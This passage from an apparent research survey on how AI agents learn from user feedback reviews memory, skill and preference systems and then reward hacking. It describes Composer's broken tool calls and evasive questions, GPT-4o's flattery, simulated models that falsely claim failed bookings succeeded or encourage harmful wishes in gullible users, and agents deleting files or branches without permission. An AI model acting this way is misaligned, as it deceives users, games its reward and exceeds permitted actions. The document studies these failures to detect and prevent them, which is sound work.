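Merging keeps the memory short but can lose details. In one sample run, the prompt recorded that a user called Avery liked herbal tea best but preferred iced tea when thirsty. After Avery switched from herbal tea to coffee, the prompt included only coffee. The iced tea preference was lost either in the merge or when the model condensed the notes for the prompt.

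A note can also apply to more or fewer situations than the user intended. Suppose the owner of the invoices is preparing documents for Northgate and tells the agent to send "these" as PDFs. If the agent stores a general preference for PDFs, it will also send them to a client whose accountant needs spreadsheets. In a similar example from Liang and colleagues, an agent has learned that Kate's favourite drink is Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy and wants tea. The agent doesn't ask what she wants because the note already seems to answer that.

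Skills can go wrong in the same way. MetaClaw, the system by Xia and colleagues, combines skills with weight training. One of its sample skills makes the agent write every date and time with the offset +08:00, which is correct for the company in their test but would be wrong for someone in New York. Another has the agent copy any file before modifying it. This is sensible for a spreadsheet, but a copy of a 41 GB phone backup might not fit on a nearly full laptop.

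### How MetaClaw divides failures and successes

MetaClaw writes skills from failures and trains the weights on the remaining trajectories:

1. For each request, the software retrieves the most relevant skills and adds them to the prompt. The agent then does the task.
2. A process reward model scores the trajectory. A failure goes to the skill writer. Any other trajectory goes into a training buffer, marked with the current version of the skill library.
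3. Once enough failures have accumulated, a language model writes new skills, which take effect from the next task.
4. The software discards every trajectory in the buffer that the agent produced with an older skill library.
5. When the user is away and the buffer holds a full batch, a cloud service trains a LoRA adapter and the new weights replace the old ones.

In the pseudocode, the skill writer runs once failures reach a threshold, but in the experiments it ran after each failed trajectory. Its input covers up to six failures at a time, with only the last 600 characters of each conversation and the first 500 of the agent's response. If the client's name appeared only before that excerpt, nothing in the input shows that the lesson applies just to that client. The update rule only adds skills, so a skill with the wrong scope stays in the library unless someone removes it.

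The software waits until the user is away to update the weights, because loading new weights briefly interrupts the agent. It treats the user as away during sleep hours the user has set (for example, 23:00 to 07:00), after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's Google Calendar. Any one of these signals can start training, and any sign that the user has returned pauses it. The software saves its progress and continues the next time the user is away.

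According to the pseudocode, failed trajectories never reach the weight update, because Xia and colleagues want to avoid penalizing the model for a mistake that a new skill has already corrected. Training can still favour better successes over worse ones because their scores differ. But this filtering depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model scores the invoice task as a success, the deletion of the phone backup goes into the training buffer, while an obvious failure such as a wrong file name does not.

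Discarding old trajectories can also prevent training. In Xia and colleagues' pseudocode, each change to the skill library empties the buffer, so if training needed 32 trajectories and a new skill appeared after every 20, the weights would never change. Elsewhere, however, they describe the buffer as accumulating data across several versions.

### What skills and training each added

Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, split into Part I (346 questions over 30 days) and Part II (588 questions over 14 days). Some questions are multiple choice, while others require the agent to create or edit files, which a program checks. In Part II, the agent has to use feedback to infer five unstated rules, such as how to name files and when to make backups.

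| Model and method | Part I: accuracy | Part I: files fully correct | Part II: accuracy | Part II: files fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no learning | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, skills | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, no learning | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, skills and weights | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

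The main result, Kimi-K2.5's rise from 21.4% to 40.6%, comes from Part I alone. Skills added 6.9 points and weight training added 12.3. Across both parts, weighted by the number of questions, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 27.4% with skills and to 40.0% with skills and weight training combined, so skills contributed about a third of the gain. Without a version that used weight training alone, we can't tell how much of the remaining gain depended on having the skills first.

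Skills helped most when the agent lacked a rule. In one case, GPT-5.2 avoided a mistake on day 19 thanks to a backup rule it had learned from a failure on day 2. Training helped Kimi-K2.5 carry out instructions more reliably. In one task, a skill gave it the correct time format, but it still left out a required field until training changed its weights. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell slightly after training.

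Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and warn that the size of the gains may not carry over to real use. In Part I, the instructions also forbid the agent to ask clarifying questions, so the test can't show whether a skill such as "confirm before destructive commands" would lead an agent to ask before deleting something.

### Why a stored correction may not change behaviour

Even a correct note has no effect if the agent ignores it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 142 corrections from one programmer's sessions with coding agents. They set aside 19 tasks with 29 preferences to check, such as removing temporary files before finishing, and gave six models the programmer's preferences in different forms.

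| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with conditions and a check | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules made no difference here, but checking whether the agent had followed them did. Some agents repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. The programmer's habits may not be typical, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the exact rates.

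TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built in response, carries a correction into later tasks in five steps:

1. A language model checks whether the user's message contains a possible lesson. If so, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to.
2. It decides whether the lesson should last and where it applies. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a project rule, while "for this refactor only" leaves the stored rules unchanged. If the scope remains unclear, the system creates no lasting rule.
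3. It compares the lesson with existing rules and adds, revises or replaces one. Every change has to rest on the user's own words.
4. If possible, it prepares a check. A program can enforce a word limit, for instance, but most rules need a language model's judgement. A separate reviewer labels test examples without seeing the expected answers, and the system activates the check only if the labels match and it gives the right result on each one.
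5. In later tasks, the system shows the agent the rules that apply and runs the checks before an action, after a file changes or before the final reply. It can block an action or ask for a revision.

To test the system, three simulated users corrected agents on ClawArena, a set of tasks with changing files and information, and on travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. The agents then did new tasks without further corrections or changes to what they had stored. The table shows the percentage of questions on which an agent broke at least one preference. PGMem is a memory system that organises a user's information as a graph.

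| Model and test | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
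| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

Well-written rules account for most of the improvement on the travel tasks. On ClawArena, the checks reduced violations by about 15 more points, and the agents did the tasks about as well as before. However, GPT-6 Luna both ran the checks and judged the final violations, so it may overlook the same violations both times. Zhou and colleagues also did not give each method the same amount of computation, so some of the advantage may come from the extra model calls.

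In a separate test of 192 instructions, the system correctly refused to store all 48 that applied to only one task and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should last, but two judges agreed that it had preserved the full meaning of only 105. As the library grew from 47 to 497 rules, the share of applicable rules the system found for a task fell from 93.3% to 80.0%.

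Many preferences can't be checked automatically. Of 31 clearly stated rules, 19 could not be judged from the data available to the software, and only 8 got a check that passed every test. The experimental version could reject an action before it happened, but the versions released for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot check only after a tool call or at the end of a reply, which would be too late to save the phone backup.

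Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely their simulated users matched people, using 790 moments from the histories of five AI researchers. The simulator issued a correction in 95.3% of the moments when the researcher had issued one, and stayed silent in 94.0% of the moments when the researcher had made no correction. Its F1 score for deciding when to correct, which accounts for both false alarms and missed corrections, was 0.906 out of 1. But its corrections captured the preference behind the researcher's correction only 66.8% of the time, so it seems much better at predicting when people object than why. This test used different user profiles from those in the main experiment.

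### Asking first and correcting afterwards

TellOnce learns only after a correction. PAHF also lets the agent ask one question before it acts if the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it. Liang and colleagues compared questions, corrections and both together in two simulated settings. In one, a household robot fetched or put away objects for 40 users, and in the other, a shopping agent for 20 users either chose products or bought nothing.

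The agents learned each user's preferences and then took a test. Next, the researchers changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. The agents received no feedback during either test.

| Method | Household: first test | Household: after the change | Shopping: first test | Shopping: after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
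| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Asking questions helped most at the start, when the agent had no notes. Once it had a clear note, it stopped asking, even if the preference had changed. After preferences changed, the agent that relied on questions did worse in the household setting than one with no memory. In the shopping setting, it still did much better than one with no memory, so outdated notes are not always worse than none.

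Corrections let the agent replace outdated notes, but only after it had made a mistake. The researchers derive an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes for an agent that uses both:

$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}.$$

*T* is the number of tasks, *K* the number of times preferences change, γ the share of tasks in which the right action is unclear, *k* the number of questions the agent asks in each unclear task, and *m* the number of possible answers per question. If 20% of 100 tasks are unclear, preferences change twice, and the agent asks one question with three possible answers in each unclear task, the limit is 2 + 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.7 mistakes. This assumes that users answer truthfully, that each question rules out enough of the wrong possibilities, and that users correct the first mistake after each change.

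The small difference between "corrections only" and "both" in the table understates the value of questions for a personal agent, because some of its mistakes can't be undone. A robot that brings the wrong drink can go back for another, but correcting the agent won't recover the lost backup. The experiments used only simulated users, and the main results came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models may need to ask fewer questions, although they can't infer a preference the user has never expressed.

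### Comparing memory, skills and weights

None of these experiments compared memory, skills and weights directly. The closest comparison is in OpenClaw-RL, where weight training and Mem0 practically tied for a single user. In the table below, the speed entries come from the systems described so far, and the other rows are inferred mostly from how each method works.

| | Memory | Skills | Weights |
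|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | From the next request | From the next task, once a model has written the skill | Seconds per update in CLaaS, days or longer in MetaClaw |
| **Cost per request** | A search and a longer prompt | A longer prompt, plus model calls for any checks | No extra text, but training costs money beforehand |
| **Readability** | Short notes in plain language | Instructions in plain language | No readable record of a single lesson |
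| **Deletion** | Delete the note and any text merged from it | Delete the skill | Remove the whole adapter, or train again without the lesson |
| **Spread of an error** | Tasks that retrieve the note | Every task that seems to match the skill | Potentially any task, and every user of a shared model |

TellOnce can add up to 24,000 characters of rules to a prompt, or roughly 6,000 tokens at four characters per token. If an agent calls its model 20 times during a task and includes the rules each time, it processes up to 120,000 extra tokens, although reusing earlier computation can reduce the work.

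Fu and colleagues recommend storing preferences as records that a user can inspect and edit, partly because an observed preference may not be real. Someone may choose a product only because it is convenient. They also want the software to show users what it stores and how to delete it. But an attacker with access to editable files can change them too, and accumulated memories can make an agent less cautious.

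### Where to keep the lessons from the invoice task

A reasonable rule for the owner's agent is to keep facts in memory and procedures in skills, back limits on its actions with a check that runs before each action, and train the weights only when the agent repeatedly fails to follow good instructions.

**Facts.** The agent should store a note under both Hale & Co. and Northgate that they are the same firm. PAHF shows, though only with simulated users, that an agent can use and revise simple notes like this. If it is unclear whether the owner's request to send PDFs applies to one client or to all of them, the agent should ask, or limit the note to Northgate until it knows more. TellOnce's tests suggest that a language model can often recognize when an instruction's scope is unclear.

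**Ways of working.** Comparing tax numbers before opening a new supplier folder belongs in a skill, because the same procedure can help with suppliers the agent hasn't seen. MetaClaw's gains from skills alone support this, as do TellOnce's lower violation rates when it supplied its rules only as text. The skill should state that it applies to invoices, since neither system reliably gets the scope right by itself.

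**Limits on actions.** A rule such as "Ask before deleting a backup" needs a check that can stop the deletion, because agents often ignore rules in their prompts. Zhou and colleagues' test supports this, since adding checks produced a 16-point gain, but it measured preferences such as tidying up files, not permission to delete them. The developer would have to include this rule from the start because the owner never objected to the deletion.

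Training the weights makes sense if the agent has the right skill and still can't carry it out across many tasks. In Part I, Kimi-K2.5's share of fully correct files rose from 2.0% to 16.5% with training, while skills alone brought no improvement. The training would have to draw on many people's tasks, because one owner provides too few.

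## When the agent learns to satisfy the measure instead of the user

A company with many users can collect enough feedback to train a model's weights, but that feedback only approximates what the users want. A model trained on it can learn to raise the measured reward without serving its purpose, which is called reward hacking. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has published two examples from its own product and described how it dealt with them.

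### Training on live use at Cursor

Jackson and colleagues train Composer, the model behind Cursor's agent, on users' responses to its work, in a cycle they call real-time RL. They turn billions of tokens of live use into rewards and adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then releases the new version if tests, including CursorBench, show no significant decline.

CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median request is 390 characters long, while task descriptions in public tests are three to eight times as long. The agent therefore has to work out what the engineer meant, as it does in daily use.

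The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day and keep the data close to on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, they find the reward noisy and need large batches to make progress.

Jackson and colleagues measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Agent edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and they come without the number of users or a margin of error. If the changes are relative, 100 dissatisfied messages would have become about 97. That is a small gain, but a company that releases several versions a day could accumulate many of them.

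The first two figures also resemble the reward, which Cursor derives from users' responses and partly from the model's edits. They show that training moved those measures as intended. To find out whether users were better off, Cursor would also need a measure that training did not reward.

### Why the exploits paid

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

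$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when *p* is lower. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer.

For an autocompletion tool, silence is often the right choice. Composer, however, had two ways to earn zero that Cursor had not intended.

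The first was a broken tool call. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained one, so Composer could avoid the negative reward for failing a task by making a broken call. It began to do this on tasks it was likely to fail.

The second was a clarifying question. Composer could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but their reward function never scored another question lower than an edit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

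An invented example shows why both exploits increased the reward. A successful edit gets a reward of +1 and a failed one gets −1. Composer succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. It also succeeds at 30% of ambiguous requests, or 80% if it asks first and gets an answer. The table gives the expected reward for each choice.

| Choice | Easy task | Hard task, clear request | Ambiguous request |
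|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the edit | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Broken tool call, example discarded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken tool call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Question, only written code scored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question, scored by the final result minus 0.1 | +0.7 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

On a hard task, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a broken call or a question has a higher reward. The same is true of any task with a success rate below 50%.

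Broken calls never earned a positive reward, but they could still become more common. When honest attempts failed, training made such attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, some of the lost probability went to broken calls, which training did not make less likely. This mechanism doesn't require the model to plan anything, although Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate.

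They fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the table, this changes the zero to −1 and makes a broken call the worst choice in every case. In a long task, though, a single faulty call may hardly change the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction, related to hindsight distillation. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and applies the correction only to that turn.

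Jackson and colleagues changed the reward function for questions but have not published the new version. The last row of the table shows one change that would work. The agent receives no reward until the task is finished, and each question subtracts 0.1 for interrupting the user. Asking then raises the expected reward only when the answer makes success more likely. A personal agent would need an exception for questions about permission. Asking the business owner about the phone backup would not make the deletion more likely to succeed, so this reward would discourage the agent from asking.

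Avoiding risky work can also improve the figures a company reports. If 70 of 100 tasks are easy and 30 are hard, an agent that attempts them all might produce edits that users keep on 63 of the easy tasks and 9 of the hard ones, or 72% overall. If the agent asks a question instead of attempting the hard tasks, users keep 63 of its 70 edits, or 90%. The share of edits kept rises by 18 points, but users keep nine fewer edits. The A/B figures for Composer 1.5 are therefore more informative alongside the rate of editing, which Cursor does monitor.

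GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot, its programming assistant. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep.

Cursor has had to correct other habits. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, it noticed that the model had started to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal for everything. Cursor can correct such habits only after someone notices them. It then adds rewards for good behaviour, and it also penalizes the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

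### Flattery in GPT-4o

Composer exploited gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward. Ratings can mislead training even without such gaps, because people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting flattery, but the company did not measure how much of the problem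 came from the ratings. An earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and a small calculation shows how that can happen. Take an honest answer that scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.6 on user ratings, and a flattering one that scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

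$$\text{honest} = 0.8 - 0.2w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The honest answer scores higher as long as the weight *w* is below 0.4. Two changes that each raise *w* by 0.25 would both pass if tested separately, but together they raise it to 0.5, where the flattering answer scores 0.75 and the honest one 0.70.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. The safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but that test was very unlikely to expose the problem because its measures included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it.

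The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model felt slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable numbers and decided to release the model, a decision it later called wrong. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. It has since said that problems of this kind can block a release even when an A/B test looks good.

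### Manipulation learned from feedback

Researchers had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's messages in conversation, and training then made the best-rated responses more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

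| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success, change the subject or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A conversation in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
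| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, which is the closest to a personal agent, the model's booking tool returned an error, but the user could see only the model's message. Admitting the error tended to get a bad rating, and a false claim of success got a good one, at least before the user tried to travel. Tang and colleagues found that real coding agents already make some false claims of this kind.

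In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when most users reward good advice. They made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they rated harmful encouragement positively. Each user had a short background description, which for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice, even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

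Such a small group is enough because the model can treat users differently. It can encourage only the users who reward it, which raises their ratings without lowering those of the other 98%, who would rate it worse if it encouraged them too. The model can use any cue that separates the two groups, and a personal agent with a detailed memory of its user has plenty of them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed existing safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, using four versions of the filter. This often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example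 by raising doubts about the weather. The filter had removed the behaviour that GPT-4o-mini recognized as harmful, but the model could still earn better ratings by avoiding bad news.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained models scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores of models that remained harmful. Reading the models' written reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either, because the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

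The study shows what training on exploitable ratings can do, but not how often real people give such ratings. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these are small models from 2024.

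### What real users have added to the evidence

Meta supplied some of the missing evidence in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used heart reactions from users of the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the researchers trained one model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward for another, based on Llama3-70B. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Then they ran an A/B test with at least a million real prompts for each version.

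| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight (0.1) | High weight (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The extra hearts came partly from the model's more cheerful tone and partly from its ending conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With a high weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

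The predictor was good at predicting heart reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions, and hearts increased when Meta trained on it. The problem was that hearts measure something other than helpfulness. The predictor gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Han and colleagues conclude that a simple search for the right weights can limit the problem, but they have no complete solution. The moderate version avoided the most obvious hacking, though its gain is uncertain and could be anywhere between about 1% and 19%.

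Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, studied a more serious kind of approval in *Who's in Charge?*. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

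In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers caution that this might partly reflect users genuinely wanting to defer to someone else's judgement. Since they only observed existing conversations, differences between users or topics may also explain part of the result.

They also found cases where harm seemed to have occurred. In one group of about 50, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once and said the words weren't their own. In another group of about 50, people had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, such as conspiracy theories, and most still held those beliefs. A personal agent that sends messages itself could easily count a sent draft as a success and might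 never record the user's regret.

These studies make the 2024 simulation's results more plausible but don't confirm the worst of them. Han and colleagues measured reward hacking with real users, but it was mostly harmless and easy to see. Sharma and colleagues found harm that users approved of, but did not show that training on those approvals had caused it. None of this work has tested with real users whether a personal agent would learn to hide failed tasks from users who can't check them.

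### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because every part of the software that turns behaviour into reward can contain a gap, but they argue that it is also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain if their work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a "bug report".

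The simulated training of Composer 2.5 gives this argument some support. In one type of task, Cursor removed a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. The model once used a leftover cache file to work out the deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. These were cheats only because the exercise was artificial. A programmer who had really lost a function would probably be glad to recover its signature from a cache. Training on live use removes such shortcuts. It may also avoid another problem. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that a model can recognize a fake environment and try tricks to get a better reward there.

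However, monitoring seems to have done more than users' complaints to reveal the cheating. Cursor's monitoring found the shortcuts in the simulated tasks and the excess questions in live use. Each user saw only a polite question, but the pattern became visible when Cursor looked at the rate of editing over many sessions. When tool calls were broken, users probably noticed that their tasks had failed, but Cursor's software was discarding those examples, so no complaint could lower the reward.

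Jackson and colleagues argue that a higher reward means a better model, provided the reward captures what users want. Real users can expose a fault only if they notice it, dislike it and react while the system can still connect the reaction to the agent's action. The reaction then has to affect the reward or reach a person at the company. Code that won't run usually meets all of these requirements. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, which makes it easier to connect the response to the edit.

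The argument fails for faults that users can't see. The user in the booking simulation discovers the lie at the airport, and the owner of the invoices may look for the phone backup months later. The SWE-chat data suggest that programmers also keep insecure code they haven't examined. In such cases, live training rewards the agent for appearing to succeed, just as a benchmark would.

It also fails for faults that users like, at least if ratings are the only evidence. The flattering GPT-4o passed an A/B test with real people. Live use then helped reveal the problem, and OpenAI recognized it within days of the full release, partly from user feedback. But people were interpreting that feedback and could stop the release. A system that automatically trained on the thumbs-up ratings every five hours might well have made the flattery worse.

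Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They argue that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That should help when the outcome shows whether the work was good. It won't help much when the agent has taken many steps that the user never sees, as in the invoice example, where the owner judged the complete outcome and was pleased.

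### Signs that a model is learning the measure

Users miss some faults and reward others, so a developer has to watch the agent's behaviour as well as its ratings. The cases above suggest several signs to look for.

| Sign | How reward hacking could cause it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits, sends or files less often | It avoids work that might fail | Finished tasks on a fixed set of requests |
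| It asks more questions | A question postpones a possible penalty | How often the answer changes what the agent does |
| It asks fewer questions or ends conversations early | Users tend to give ratings as they leave | Whether users return with the same request |
| More examples drop out of the training data | Some failures escape the reward | The share that drops out on hard and easy tasks |
| Approval rises but task success doesn't | The agent flatters users or hides failures | The agent's reports against the tool results |
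| Users drop requests after a tool error | The agent talks them out of the task | How often users drop requests when no error occurs |
| A stock phrase or a single tool takes over | The habit often coincides with a reward | Word and tool counts from the previous version |

None of these signs is proof by itself. An agent may edit less because users have started asking it for explanations, so it helps to compare the old and new versions on the same requests. Training on edits made Composer ask too many questions and training on hearts made Meta's chatbot ask too few, so the direction of a change isn't a reliable guide either. Cursor tests some of these habits separately, including whether the model edits code when the user only asked a question and how it handles ambiguous requests and interruptions.

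Approval and success should be measured with separate evidence, because users can thank the agent more often and keep more of its work when it has only become more persuasive. For the invoice task, a program could compare the number of invoices in the mailbox with the number in the folders, and a person could review a sample of the deletions.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If 2% of conversations come from vulnerable users, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them about 36% of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36). Williams and colleagues checked more directly by giving the same model two situations that differed only in the description of the user's character. A developer could test a personal agent the same way by changing the information about the user in its memory and comparing its advice, its reports of failed tasks and its readiness to act.

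## Unsafe habits learned from actions that seemed to succeed

Composer avoided a penalty by making broken tool calls, which got no work done. An agent can also learn an unsafe habit while doing good work. If the user likes the result, a reward based on their reaction can reinforce the action even if they hadn't permitted it.

In the invoice task, the owner's thanks also reward the unasked deletion of the phone backup, so training on this record makes the agent more likely to delete an old backup the next time a disk is full. Six weeks later, the owner's phone breaks and they look for the backup. At Cursor's pace of one training round every five hours, the model would have gone through about 200 rounds by then. The owner's complaint would also arrive in a new session, where nothing connects it to the deletion.

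Real agents take this kind of initiative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent set out to delete branches on the remote server too, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name. If that guess had been right, the user would probably have been pleased, and the record would have shown a success.

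### Why the scores favour not asking

Suppose an agent freeing disk space can either delete large old files immediately or ask first. In this made-up example, deleting immediately pleases the user 95% of the time, but the other 5% of the time the user needed the file and complains. Asking first pleases the user 80% of the time, and the interruption annoys them the other 20%.

| Choice | Score of +1 | Score of −1 | Average score | Average if each lost file costs 100 |
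|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | −4.05 |
| Ask first | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Training on the scores favours deleting without asking. If each lost file really costs 100, though, the true average is 0.95 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, and asking is far better. In general, if a lost file costs *c*, the two choices are equal when

$$0.95 - 0.05c = 0.60,$$

which gives *c* = 7. Deleting at once is therefore the better habit only when losing a file is less than seven times as bad as a pleased user is good. That may be true of an old installer, which the owner can download again, but hardly of the only copy of someone's photographs.

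A score limited to +1, 0 and −1, such as the one in OpenClaw-RL, can't show how serious a mistake was. A lost backup and a badly formatted date both get −1, and a majority vote doesn't help because its result is one of the same three values. A developer could use a wider scale, but the judge would then have to estimate the damage, often from a record that shows only a file's name and size.

The average of 0.90 also depends on the training data including every loss. If users thank the agent right away and discover the losses only after training, every deletion scores +1 and the average rises to 1.00. An agent that learns from one person may go a long time without causing a loss. If each deletion has a 5% risk of loss, the chance that 20 in a row cause none is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.

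### How often people check

A logged approval is weak evidence that the user meant to permit an action if people approve requests without reading them. The approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code has risen from 93% to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, but users seem to pay more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

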